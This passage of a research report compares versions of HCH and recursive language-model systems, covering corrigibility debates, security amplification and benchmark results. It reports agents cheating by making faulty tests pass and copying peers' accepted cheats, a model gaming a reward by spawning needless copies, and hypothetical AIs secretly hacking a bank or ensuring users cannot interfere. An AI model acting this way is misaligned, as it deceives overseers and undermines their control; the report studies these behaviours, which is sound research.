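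So it matters who has to follow the instruction. If it only forbids starting such a computation, the safeguard depends on the node that sets it up, which must understand the program well enough to know what it will do. If it also forbids taking part in one, every H has to refuse to apply fixed rules to data they can't see, which would rule out finding the largest of a million house prices or merging two sorted lists. The sensible reading is probably that H may carry out a procedure if somebody has understood what it does, and that nodes further down have to trust whoever started it. Indirection makes even this rule harder to enforce, because when a separate inner tree chooses each step of the outer tree, the decision to run a program can be spread over many people, none of whom knows that they are making it.

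The program can also come from outside. One commenter on meta-execution pointed out that it is Turing complete, so it allows agents that will run any program described in their input. Such an agent would shield every H from a harmful text and still follow the instructions in the text as a whole. A carefully instructed H wouldn't necessarily behave like this, but the example shows that keeping each H uncorrupted is not enough to keep the system uncorrupted.

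Commenters raised several objections to the proviso. One doubted that an H who sees only small pieces of a task could do anything complex without running arbitrary Turing machines. Hubinger shared this doubt but answered that it concerned whether HCH can compete with other systems, not whether it is aligned. The commenter replied that alignment would then be too easy to achieve. An HCH of people instructed to answer only simple arithmetic questions would be perfectly aligned and useless, so the claim that HCH is aligned means little unless it specifies a level of ability. Hubinger called this a good point and said he had meant that an HCH of carefully instructed people is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

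Another commenter observed that human society also consists of humans, yet often does things no single intelligent person would choose to do. A third thought other bans would be needed too, such as a ban on searching for the text that gets the most approval. Specifying such rules while keeping the system capable could take a lot more alignment work, and this commenter suspected that many problems can't be solved without such a search.

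Hubinger also said he thinks H generally needs to see a lot at once, and that he doubts a system of small pieces can do very much. His defence therefore applies to weak HCH, or to a version with pointers that H opens freely, but not to meta-execution as Christiano wanted to use it, where H is meant to see very little.

### Protecting H from the input

Christiano wanted this because some inputs may corrupt whoever reads them, such as a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat, or an odd pattern that exploits a quirk of H's mind. A corrupted node could then spread the attack through its own messages. Security amplification is his name for making the group harder to corrupt than its members are.

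The argument in *universality and security amplification* has three parts. First, H can break tasks into simpler pieces, so that no individual has to consider anything as complex as the original query. Second, every query below a certain complexity is safe for H to read. Third, if all the individuals behave corrigibly (roughly, they help the user and leave the user in control), so does the group. To define complexity, Christiano imagines being asked to pick a query at random and using some strategy that isn't actively evil. Queries with a fair chance of being picked this way count as simple. A text that would corrupt its reader should be very unlikely to come up unless someone is looking for it.

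Weak HCH can't offer this protection, because the first H has to read the whole question, whereas in meta-execution the question starts out closed.

Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argued that the protection takes away too much of H's ability. The loss of H's French is one example of a general problem. Much of what people know how to do is stored in a form they can't inspect, and they can use it only when they meet a task in its natural form. Dai thought this applies to understanding requests and being helpful, as well as to skills like translation. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so an H who sees fragments will take requests too literally without knowing it. As Dai tried to describe it, being helpful involves building a picture of the user, using it to interpret the request, and then balancing the request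 against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. People could write down instructions for hardly any of that.

The system could try to learn these things from people outside it, as Christiano proposed for translation. Dai objected that the nodes would then contribute little except the ability to follow literal instructions, so it wasn't clear why not to use ordinary machine learning directly. He also objected that the original dilemma would return, because large inputs might corrupt the outside person, while small ones wouldn't draw out everything that person knows.

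### Twenty words in small pieces

In the discussion under the post, Dai asked Christiano to show how the system would work out what a particular 20-word sentence means. It begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and goes on to say that they couldn't sit still for longer than a few seconds. Christiano sketched a procedure. A node receives a pointer to the list of words and considers each way of cutting the list in two. For every cut, it does the following:

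1. Ask for the most plausible meanings of the first part, and how plausible each one is.
2. Ask the same about the second part.
3. For each pair of meanings, ask what the two parts could mean together, and how plausible that would be.

One of the cuts comes after "class". The first part might come back as a noun phrase that refers to {y} and whose use implies {x}. The second might come back as a verb phrase that implies {z} and means that its subject satisfies {w}. Each letter in braces is a pointer to another message. A node can combine the two parts to conclude that the sentence means {x} and {z} hold and {y} satisfies {w}, without opening any of the four messages. Other nodes then judge how plausible this meaning is, for instance by considering its implications or searching a database for similar constructions.

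Christiano remarked that doing the whole tree is exponentially slow. A 20-word sentence can be cut in 19 places, and each part can be cut again, down to single words. The number of questions about what a phrase means, ignoring all other questions, triples with each added word and reaches 3¹⁹, or about 1.16 billion, for this sentence. The sentence contains only 210 different phrases, so a system that stored the meaning of each phrase would need to work out 210 meanings.

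The sentence's ambiguity is a bigger difficulty than the amount of work involved. Dai chose the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. It can mean that certain children couldn't sit still, or that undisciplined children in general tended not to. Christiano said that finding the second meaning would take a much deeper tree, and he wasn't sure it could be done without a very large database search or an explicit search through nearby meanings. A fluent reader can notice it without any of that. Christiano's example shows that people can do useful work on small, safe inputs, but it also supports Dai's claim about what they lose when limited to them.

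Earlier in the discussion, Dai had asked what H is for in such a system. If people can't use their native abilities, they seem to be "human transistors" carrying out an algorithm by hand, so why not put the algorithm on a computer? Christiano gave two answers. The more important one, he thought, was that the algorithm might work but be far too slow to run, and amplification with distillation is a way to get a fast approximation of it. The other was that a person reading even a small input can respond more flexibly than any program written in advance. The first answer doesn't require a person, and Christiano put the chance that none would be needed at about 50%, if the approach works.

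### Mistakes and betrayals

Much of the disagreement was about which failures count as failures of corrigibility. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI secretly hacks into a bank because it hasn't understood that the user would object. Dai considered this a failure of corrigibility, but Christiano considered it a mistake of competence that a capable system should easily avoid. In Christiano's view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack *because* it knew the user would otherwise correct it.

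Under Christiano's narrower meaning, small pieces don't need to preserve everything H knows. He hoped for a basic set of abilities that would never lead the system to resist correction and would become more competent as the tree grew, including at understanding users. He agreed that these abilities would not be enough to spot ambiguity reliably at first. He called Dai's post a "reasonable but not decisive objection", which seems fair. Meta-execution still has a period when the system tries to help its users but understands them badly. How dangerous this is depends on what people let the system do during that period.

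William Saunders, who also took part in the discussion, described a trade-off in how much each node sees. A system whose nodes see a lot could be competent but might end up deliberately pursuing bad outcomes, while one whose nodes see very little could be free of bad intent but too incompetent to keep the user in control. He was unsure whether any point in between is good enough on both counts.

Christiano himself pointed out a gap in the last part of the security argument: "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." He hoped to show that each round of amplification preserves alignment, but said this wasn't automatic. In one example, a node asks what the user wants, then asks another node what behaviour is best according to those values. The second node might reasonably conclude that the best plan includes making sure the user can't interfere. Nothing in the question indicates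 that the values are only a guess about a living person who might want to correct it. Christiano advised asking instead what one should do *given* that this is one's best guess about the user's values. Similarly, if H asks for the fastest way to make the user some toast, H should also ask for the pros and cons.

A careless question can do this damage in weak HCH too, but there the second node reads the values in plain text and may notice that something is wrong. In meta-execution, a node may see only a pointer to the values, and the warning signs may be spread across a hundred nodes.

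### Finding the node that went wrong

Suppose the system mistranslates a sentence and the customer complains. A neural network learns from this by a standard calculation of how much each weight contributed to the error. Dai wanted to know what the equivalent would be for a tree of people, since H doesn't change.

Saunders suggested running several versions of a question in parallel, using different approaches. Dai objected that this won't help if every H shares the mistake, for instance because linguistics as a whole is wrong about something. Saunders then proposed tracing the error down from the top, where the right answer is now known, by asking how each subquestion's answer would have to change to make the final answer more correct, and repeating this at each lower level. Tracing the error should take about as much work as producing the translation did, since each node needs only one visit.

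Dai doubted that anyone could do the tracing. Suppose the system had two large subtrees, one estimating the likelihood of meaning A and the other of meaning B, and it picked the wrong meaning. The fault could lie in any of thousands of small judgements, or in how a node combined its answers. A programmer debugging translation software can use their knowledge of the language to judge whether each part's output makes sense, but an H who sees only fragments can't.

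Christiano didn't expect to rely on tracing anyway. He would add the failure to a store of experiences and trust the procedure that uses that store to make decisions. He aimed to make fewer errors than a system trained by reinforcement learning, not to correct them in the same way. Dai and Saunders kept asking how that procedure could be efficient, since a record of every experience is too big to consult at every node, and someone has to decide what to include in a summary.

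Some of the additions strengthen the case for safety and others weaken it. Agent pointers make errors easier to trace, since P can go back and ask how an agent reached its answer, and immutability keeps the agent's old state available for this. Closed data pointers make errors harder to catch, because a node that passes on an answer without reading it can't notice that the answer is absurd.

### Crowd workers, tables and manuals

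Saunders argued that people often trust HCH for the wrong reason, because they picture the wrong H. They imagine Bob, a crowd worker who gets a question in ordinary language, thinks for a short while and asks other crowd workers for help. Since Bob is decent and reasons like a human, they conclude that the system should be safe. Saunders thought this account was incomplete because it doesn't explain why a very large system of Bobs wouldn't at some point hand control to an unsafe process, on purpose or by accident.

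In a second picture, a lookup table replaces Bob as H. A team of AI safety researchers led by Alice has written down 100 million queries meant to cover all human reasoning, and for each one has specified the subquestions to ask and the code to combine the answers. Any trust in the system rests on the team's expertise, proofs and tests. In a third picture, the table would be too large to write out, so Alice's team writes a manual, which Bob studies and applies under supervision. Bob is then in effect a compressed version of the table. Saunders wanted people to keep the table and the manual in mind when asking whether HCH might be safe, because in both cases somebody has thought about how the system could fail.

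Dai replied that these versions also lose part of the appeal of Christiano's approach. It was meant to learn to reason in ways people endorse, without researchers having to find and solve every important problem of reasoning in advance. With a table, researchers have to do that work after all. Saunders agreed to some extent. A person with a manual can still understand a query with a typo that would make a table fail, though someone who sees only small inputs has few chances to notice anything. The team could also add misspelled versions of every query, or a thousand sanity checks.

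Saunders's argument also applies to weak HCH, since a crowd worker there could also have a manual. But meta-execution in small pieces needs the manual far more. The less H can see, the less H can use common sense, and the more the system's safety depends on whoever wrote the instructions. "Just a bunch of humans" is therefore a misleading description of a million people applying rules to closed pointers, though it describes weak HCH well. Dai wished that Christiano had published a warning in big letters telling readers to throw out their old intuitions.

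### When nodes can read each other's work

In every version discussed so far, a bad answer goes to the node that asked for it, which can reject it. If nodes can also write to a memory that every other node reads, as in the literal reading of Zhu's FAQ, one bad answer can reach the whole tree at once. Experiments with teams of AI agents give some idea of what might happen then.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. In the team conditions, agents could open a shared file with their teammates' code from the previous round, usually labelled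 "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% did, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. To isolate the cause, Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% in the older gpt-4.1. (The 44% is high partly because agents had been told that passing the visible tests meant acceptance, which was enough by itself to make many of them cheat.) Even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated as well.

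Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first cheat appeared, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In the smaller experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

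In these results, the same model with the same rule behaved very differently once it could read its peers' work. This undermines an assumption people might make about strong HCH, that a node that behaves well alone will also behave well when it can see what other nodes are doing. The finding matters for any recursive system in which a model stands in for H and branches share a workspace.

The experiments don't test HCH, though. Teammates all worked on the same problem, none of them split a task or combined answers, and no parent decided which results to use. The models also had a motive that H shouldn't have, since they had to pass a faulty test to have their work accepted. A node following the rule "return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you" would report the fault, but a trained stand-in for H might not follow that rule under pressure.

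The experiments also don't show that writable memory is the problem. No agent could alter a teammate's entry, so the cheats spread through a record that was already immutable as far as the agents were concerned. Immutability stops one node from changing data that another relies on, but a node can still read a bad example and copy it. Ought's version limits the spread because a node sees another branch's work only if someone passes it a pointer.

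One pair of results bears more directly on the difference between weak and strong HCH. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, to see whether the habit of cheating would carry over. When the same agent continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, against 32% if their first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting afresh from notes removed most of the effect. The experiment tested one model on one kind of task, but the results are what one would expect if weak HCH's forgetfulness, which wastes work when the same lemma must be proved many times, also acts as a safeguard.

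## Which versions have been built and tested?

The first experiments on amplification involved no people and no ordinary language. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on five kinds of puzzle, with a short program in the role of H. In one puzzle, a shuffled list sends each of up to 64 items to another, and the question is where an item ends up after a given number of moves. For five moves, H does the following:

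1. Ask a copy of the model X where the item is after two moves.
2. Ask another copy where an item starting from there is after two more.
3. Look up the last move in the list.

H can only look up single moves in the list, while X processes the whole list before it answers. The paper calls H's lookups primitive questions, because the correct answers come straight from the puzzle. Each copy of X receives a question and returns a short answer, and H can't ask that copy a follow-up question. The copies share one encoded version of the list, which none of them can change.

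If H kept splitting a question about 63 moves until it could answer each part with lookups alone, the tree would have five levels, with questions about 63, 31, 15, 7 and 3 moves. It would have 31 nodes and make 63 lookups, as many as following the list one move at a time. Training avoids this work because X can already answer a question about 31 moves directly.

The other puzzles involve chains of definitions, sums over a table of values, and routes and labels in graphs. X learned all five nearly as fast as a neural network trained on the correct answers, using roughly twice the computation per question. The comparison network needed tens of millions of correct answers, while X's training called on H only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, because a second model learned to imitate H and took over the splitting. Accuracy fell slightly with each level, since the team relies on several answers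 from X and X imitates the team imperfectly, but in these puzzles the loss was small enough for training to succeed.

Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a programmed H can't show whether people can split realistic tasks. Two other projects involved people.

### People who see one piece each

Ought ran its experiments under the name "factored cognition". In one format, relay programming, each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed the code and notes to somebody new. Ought calls this arrangement iteration, here with a real person at every step. The notes were the only record of what earlier programmers had been thinking, and nobody could go back and ask them.

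A later experiment, which Ought described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was closer to a tree. Ought wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether a single step was valid, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. The judgements exposed some of the bad arguments, because arguments for false claims often contained an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about individual steps, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. That is a poor sign for a tree with thousands of nodes. However, the participants were ordinary people with brief instructions, and better guidelines might have helped.

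Ought then moved from experiments with people to software and built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise scientific papers. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI applied recursion to a real task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by Jeff Wu, Christiano and colleagues. A version of GPT-3 summarises short sections of a novel, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until a single summary covers the book. Each call to the model receives a section of text or some lower-level summaries, along with summaries of what came just before, and returns a new summary, but it can't query an earlier call about details missing from that call's summary.

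The split was meant to make the model's work easy to judge. People trained the model by writing summaries and comparing the model's attempts. At each step they needed to read only what the model had read, so they could supervise a book's summary without reading the whole book. The results were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written summaries for only about 5% of books. The structure itself can also lose information. If a clue in chapter 3 seems unimportant at the time, the first summary may omit it, and later calls cannot recover it.

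Longer context windows have since made the recursion unnecessary for many books. A 100,000-word novel is perhaps 130,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), and GPT-5, released in 2025, can read 272,000 at once. However, a model that can read a long text may still use it badly, and this problem led to the best-known recursive system of recent years.

### A long prompt stored as a variable

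Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, start from the observation that language models get worse as their prompts get longer, especially when the answer depends on many parts of the prompt. In their design, the top-level model, or root, doesn't read the prompt at first. The prompt is a variable in a Python session, and the root sees only its length, a short extract and instructions for getting at the rest. The root then works in a loop:

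1. Write some code, for example to print a passage or cut the prompt into chunks.
2. Run it and see the beginning of whatever it prints.
3. Write more code in light of the result, or name the variable that holds the final answer.

The code can also call a model, which makes the system recursive. Suppose the prompt contains thousands of short questions, and the task is to find out whether more of them are about people or places. Python can count labels but can't determine what a question is about. The root can write a loop that sends 50 questions at a time to a model, stores the labels it returns, and counts them.

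In the standard version, with a recursion depth of 1, each subcall goes to an ordinary language model. The root's code sends it up to about 500,000 characters of text, and it returns text. The subcall keeps no memory, so the root can't consult it again, but the root's own variables persist for the whole run. Subcalls have no access to one another's work unless the root copies one answer into the next prompt. In one example from the instructions, the root does this to pass running notes from one section of a book to the next. At depth 2 or 3, a subcall can itself be a full recursive model, with its own Python session and its own copy of the part it works on.

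Zhang and colleagues tested depths 0 to 3, where depth 0 has the Python session but no subcalls. The root model was either GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the subcalls, or Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters. CodeQA questions are about large collections of program files, and each BrowseComp-Plus question requires evidence from several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG requires labelling almost every line of the input and combining the labels, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing almost every pair of lines. The scores below are percentages.

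| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, one call | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
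| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Only the last two columns allow a fair comparison with a single call, because some or all of the inputs in the first two were too long for one. On OOLONG, where the input fits, GPT-5 scored 44.0 in a single call and 56.0 at depth 1, while the average cost per question rose from 14 to 43 cents. On OOLONG-Pairs, with inputs of only 32,000 tokens, a single call failed almost completely at 16 cents, and depth 1 scored 58.0 at 33 cents. Depth 0, which makes no subcalls, scored lower than depth 1 on this task and cost more, at 69 cents.

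Costs vary a lot between questions. At depth 2, GPT-5 cost an average of $1.10 per OOLONG question, with a standard deviation of $3.25 because a few runs went badly wrong and kept making calls. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of subcalls for basic tasks unless its instructions included an extra warning.

Another experiment shows how much depends on the way a task is split. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of linked subproblems, the newer GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% in one call and 50.6% at depth 1, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. The model could solve many of the problems in pieces, but it often split them badly on its own. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to break the problems down, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%.

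### Do more levels help?

In the table, deeper recursion does not consistently raise or lower scores. GPT-5 improved with every extra level on OOLONG-Pairs, while Qwen3-Coder got worse with every extra level on CodeQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's lower average at greater depths to syntax errors in its code, which full recursive subcalls repeat at deeper levels. The scores are also noisy, since OOLONG has 50 questions and OOLONG-Pairs only 20. The rise from 56.0 to 58.0 on OOLONG amounts to one more correct answer.

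*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and added depth 2. Each score comes from one run of 20 questions. The simpler task was to find a single fact hidden in a long text.

| Task and model | One call | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Hidden fact, Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
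| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's jump from 0.0 to 42.1, the strongest apparent evidence for recursion here, is misleading. Wang found that DeepSeek had the right answers in the single-call run but scored zero because it wrapped them in long explanations instead of using the required format. Kimi K2, which followed the format, scored much higher with one call than with recursion.

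Deeper recursion was also slow. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find the hidden fact in one call, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In one of its stranger failures, the depth-2 system was asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text and replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Somewhere in the calls it had stopped using the text and answered from general knowledge.

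*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) makes a sharper comparison by switching off only the subcalls. It uses the same two root models and three of the same benchmarks as Zhang and colleagues. Each cell below gives the score without subcalls, then the score at depth 1.

| Model and task | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
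| GPT-5, CodeQA | 58.0 → 62.0 | 65.2 → 59.5 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 → 91.3 | 89.7 → 86.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 → 56.0 | 50.5 → 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 66.0 → 56.0 | 53.8 → 59.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 → 44.7 | 36.3 → 37.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 → 48.0 | 39.1 → 45.7 |

For both models, the two papers' results conflict on whether subcalls help or hurt on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. Subcalls probably make little difference on these tasks, and chance determines whether they appear to help or hurt. The results agree only on OOLONG, where subcalls helped every time. This makes sense because code can search for the few passages that matter in CodeQA or BrowseComp-Plus, but OOLONG requires reading nearly every line of the input.

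Alizadeh and colleagues concluded that recursion isn't the main source of the system's success. Their alternative runs the program-writing model eight times, keeps the runs that agree on the most common answer, and picks one of these based on the model's reported confidence and how long it took to reason. Without any subcalls, this method scored 60.7 on OOLONG with GPT-5, against 53.0 for a single run with subcalls. They describe the two methods as having the same time budget, which is true of elapsed time because the eight runs happen in parallel, but eight runs take far more computation than one. When both sides got eight runs, subcalls again raised the OOLONG score, from 60.7 to 65.5 with GPT-5 and from 45.9 to 51.8 with Qwen3-Coder.

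Tool-using agents on longer projects show a similar pattern. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) tested a system on research and everyday office-style tasks with recursion depths of 1, 2 and 3 and limits of two to six agents. Letting subagents start their own subagents tended to lower scores and use more tokens, and performance generally peaked with four agents.

A proof by Yang and colleagues suggests that one or two levels of recursion won't help much. They showed that if the depth of recursion stays fixed as problems grow, a recursive model can solve no more than a model that manages a single context well, for instance by summarising as it goes. The gains at depth 1 on OOLONG therefore probably come from giving each call a shorter text, which models handle better, rather than from recursion itself.

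Depth 1 was still a common choice at the end of 2026. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses it, with the same model for the root and the subcalls, and truncates the root's printed output at 20,000 characters. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies the stricter arrangement of Yang and colleagues, which allows more levels.

### Training a model to delegate

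Most of these tests used models that had not been trained to use recursion and only had instructions in the prompt for making subcalls. Their failures at greater depth may therefore be weak evidence about what a trained model could do. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 1,000 recorded runs of a larger related model, which improved its scores as a recursive model by a median of 28%.

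In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained every node of the tree. A node can start a new copy of the same model with a goal and, for some tasks, a piece of text. The copy has its own context, can start copies of its own, and returns its result in the format the parent requested. The parent can run several copies at once, but each request starts a new one. Each node is rewarded for completing its own task, and in some experiments it also earns a bonus that depends on the share of its children that succeed.

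With a reward R, the rule is

R = (the node's own success) + λ × (the average success of its immediate children),

where λ sets the size of the bonus. The average matters. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful children instead, the model learned to launch lots of copies on easy, unnecessary tasks, and after about 40 training steps its success on the real task collapsed.

The trained recursive model was compared with a single agent on three benchmarks. The first is a crafting game in which making an object may require making its parts, and the parts of those parts. The second asks questions about very long transcripts of role-playing games, and the third requires a series of web searches. Step counts and times are averages over the tasks on which both systems had some success.

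| Task | Success, single agent | Success, recursive | Steps, single and recursive | Seconds, single and recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, hardest level | 20% | 88% | 252 and 694 | 180.0 and 73.3 |
| Long transcripts (average score) | 0.203 | 0.320 | 7.1 and 61.5 | 12.6 and 175.4 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 5.2 and 121.2 | 13.3 and 233.0 |

The crafting result is the best evidence so far for deep recursion. Both systems trained only on objects that take four to six levels of crafting. The hardest objects take seven to nine, and the recursive model handled them by delegating up to ten levels deep, although its delegation had been capped at six levels in training. The single agent had enough context to hold the whole problem, so the recursive model's advantage didn't come from having more context. But the game suits recursion unusually well, because each part of an object is a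 smaller problem of the same kind.

The other two tasks give weaker evidence for deep recursion. On the transcripts, nearly all successful runs used a single layer of subagents. The web questions did involve several layers, but the recursive model took 23 times as many steps on the questions that both systems could answer. Recursion saves time only when subagents can work in parallel. The model ran 84% of its subagents in parallel in the crafting game but under 2% in web research, where each search depends on the last.

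Training requires a way to judge whether each subtask went well. A game can check this exactly, but for the transcripts and the web research, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a judge. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained the recursive model to write its own criteria for each subtask and judge the results. Its average scores on two text-based games were 5.38 and 13.14 points higher than those of strong recursive systems without this training. They argue that learning to judge subtasks also makes the model better at doing them, since the same network does both. Using the same network also means that a blind spot in the model could affect both the work and the judgement.

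### Agents that a parent can message again

In all the systems above, a helper answers once and the parent can't send it another message. Commercial coding agents don't have this restriction. In Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's models read, write and run code, the main agent can start subagents and later send them more messages.

A new subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the parent passes on only the text of its request, so the request has to include any file names, error messages or decisions the subagent needs. The subagent also loads its own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's. The parent gets back only the subagent's final message and an identifier.

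The parent can use the identifier to continue the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the resumed subagent keeps its full history, including its earlier tool calls, their results and its reasoning. If a subagent has read 40 files to find a bug, the parent can ask what else it noticed in the twelfth. The program stores this history in a separate file, so the subagent keeps it even if the program condenses the parent's conversation because it is too long. By default the file lasts 30 days. The program can also condense the subagent's own history when its context fills up, which may lose early details. Two built-in types of subagent, for exploring code and planning changes, answer once and return no identifier.

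Subagents with the messaging tool can also write to any agent whose name or identifier they know, and a subagent can write to the agent that launched it. If one subagent resumes another that has finished, the reply goes to the subagent that resumed it. By default, subagents can start their own subagents to a depth of three layers, with up to 20 running at a time.

Unlike the agent pointers in Ought's design, an identifier in Claude Code always leads to the subagent's latest state, so two agents that write to a third share one history. An agent can keep a starting point intact by using a fork, a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation so far. It can send several forks to try different approaches from the same point.

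Files are a second kind of shared memory. Subagents start in the same folder as the main agent. Unless the user gives it a separate copy of the project, a subagent that is allowed to edit files can change what the others will read, as in the example of the rearranged hospital list. OpenAI's system for building agents also has tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents, and it comes with a warning that agents editing the same files must coordinate their changes.

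Anthropic recommends keeping a task in the main conversation when it needs frequent back-and-forth, and using subagents for self-contained work that can end in a summary. So even where follow-up messages are available, it advises delegating mostly through one request and one answer.

### One answer or a conversation, on equal compute

None of the experiments described here compares weak and strong structures on equal compute. They vary the depth of the tree, switch subcalls on and off, or compare a tree with a single agent, but their helpers answer only once. The closest result is Vaid's comparison between agents that continued a conversation and new agents given only written notes, but it measured cheating, not the quality of the work.

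Researchers could easily set up such an experiment by giving the same model the same tasks and budget, with and without the messaging tool. The budget would have to be measured in tokens or money, because counting nodes would favour the strong version. In HCH, a follow-up question to an agent counts as one more node however much the agent remembers. A language model, however, has to process its whole history each time it resumes, or reuse stored work at a reduced price. For an agent with 100,000 tokens of history, ten short follow-up questions mean processing about a million tokens. Ten new agents that each read a 2,000-token note would process about 20,000. The new agents would therefore do better on the same budget, unless the answers depended on something the note left out.

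## Which version should a given system be measured against?

Christiano, Ought and Hubinger each describe more than one version of HCH, but none gives a rule for choosing which one to compare a practical system with. Writing by them and others does suggest where to start.

Christiano came to use "HCH" on its own to mean the strong version. He was naming the ideal for his own training scheme, in which nodes can hold conversations and pass on pointers, so his usage gives little reason to measure a system that can do neither against strong HCH.

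Ought compares systems feature by feature. It starts with one person answering alone, then adds recursion, the two kinds of pointer, edits and so on, asking each time what the feature makes possible and what problems it causes. The form of a node's workspace is a separate choice, which could be a plain list of actions, an outline or a computational notebook. This vocabulary is good for describing a real system, but Ought developed it for designing systems and doesn't say when a system counts as approximating an ideal.

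The commenter who objected to lasting subtree IDs thought the IDs increase capability but reduce security. If that is right, a developer who replaces weak HCH with strong HCH as the ideal gets a more ambitious target and a weaker argument for safety.

### Matching the version to the channels

These views are compatible, and together they suggest a procedure, which is original to this report. A call is one run of a model on one request, the practical counterpart of a node. A channel is any way one call can affect another.

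1. List every channel in the system.
2. Find the weakest version of HCH that permits all of them. Start with weak HCH. Add data pointers if a call can pass on data it hasn't read. Add agent pointers if a call can send another message to one that has already answered, or can tell a third call how to reach it. Add indirection if calls choose an agent's next step while seeing its situation only through pointers.
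3. Write down the differences that remain, such as finite depth, a model in place of H, or memory that calls can overwrite.

"Permits" must be read strictly here, so that each call corresponds to one node and that node can send what the call sends. Weak HCH can imitate a system with pointers by reconstructing its memory one cell at a time, but imitating 20 steps this way would take more than a million nodes, and the result would no longer describe the original system.

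The list has to include everything the system allows, whether or not its designers intended it. If two subagents can both edit the same web page, there is a channel between them even if their instructions never mention it.

Overwritable memory appears in step 3 because the only account of HCH that permits it is a literal reading of Zhu's FAQ, and that reading is too vague to use as a standard.

### Why not use one version for everything?

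Comparing every system with weak HCH would count useful systems as failures, even though weak HCH has the shortest definition and the clearest argument for safety. For example, a system can find the highest of a million house prices by handing out unread pieces of the list, which weak HCH can't do. By the weak standard, handing out the pieces is a fault, and the developer could correct it only by making the system useless for the task.

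This kind of departure can help a lot in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested a coding agent called OpenCode with the user's long prompt either placed directly in the model's context or stored in a file that the agent could open as needed. With GPT-5, using the file raised the score from 32% to 52% on OOLONG, where the prompt fits in the context, and from 18% to 64% on CodeQA, where some prompts don't. With Qwen3-Coder, it lowered the OOLONG score from 36% to 24%. Still, it would be odd to describe the improvement with GPT-5 as a step away from the ideal.

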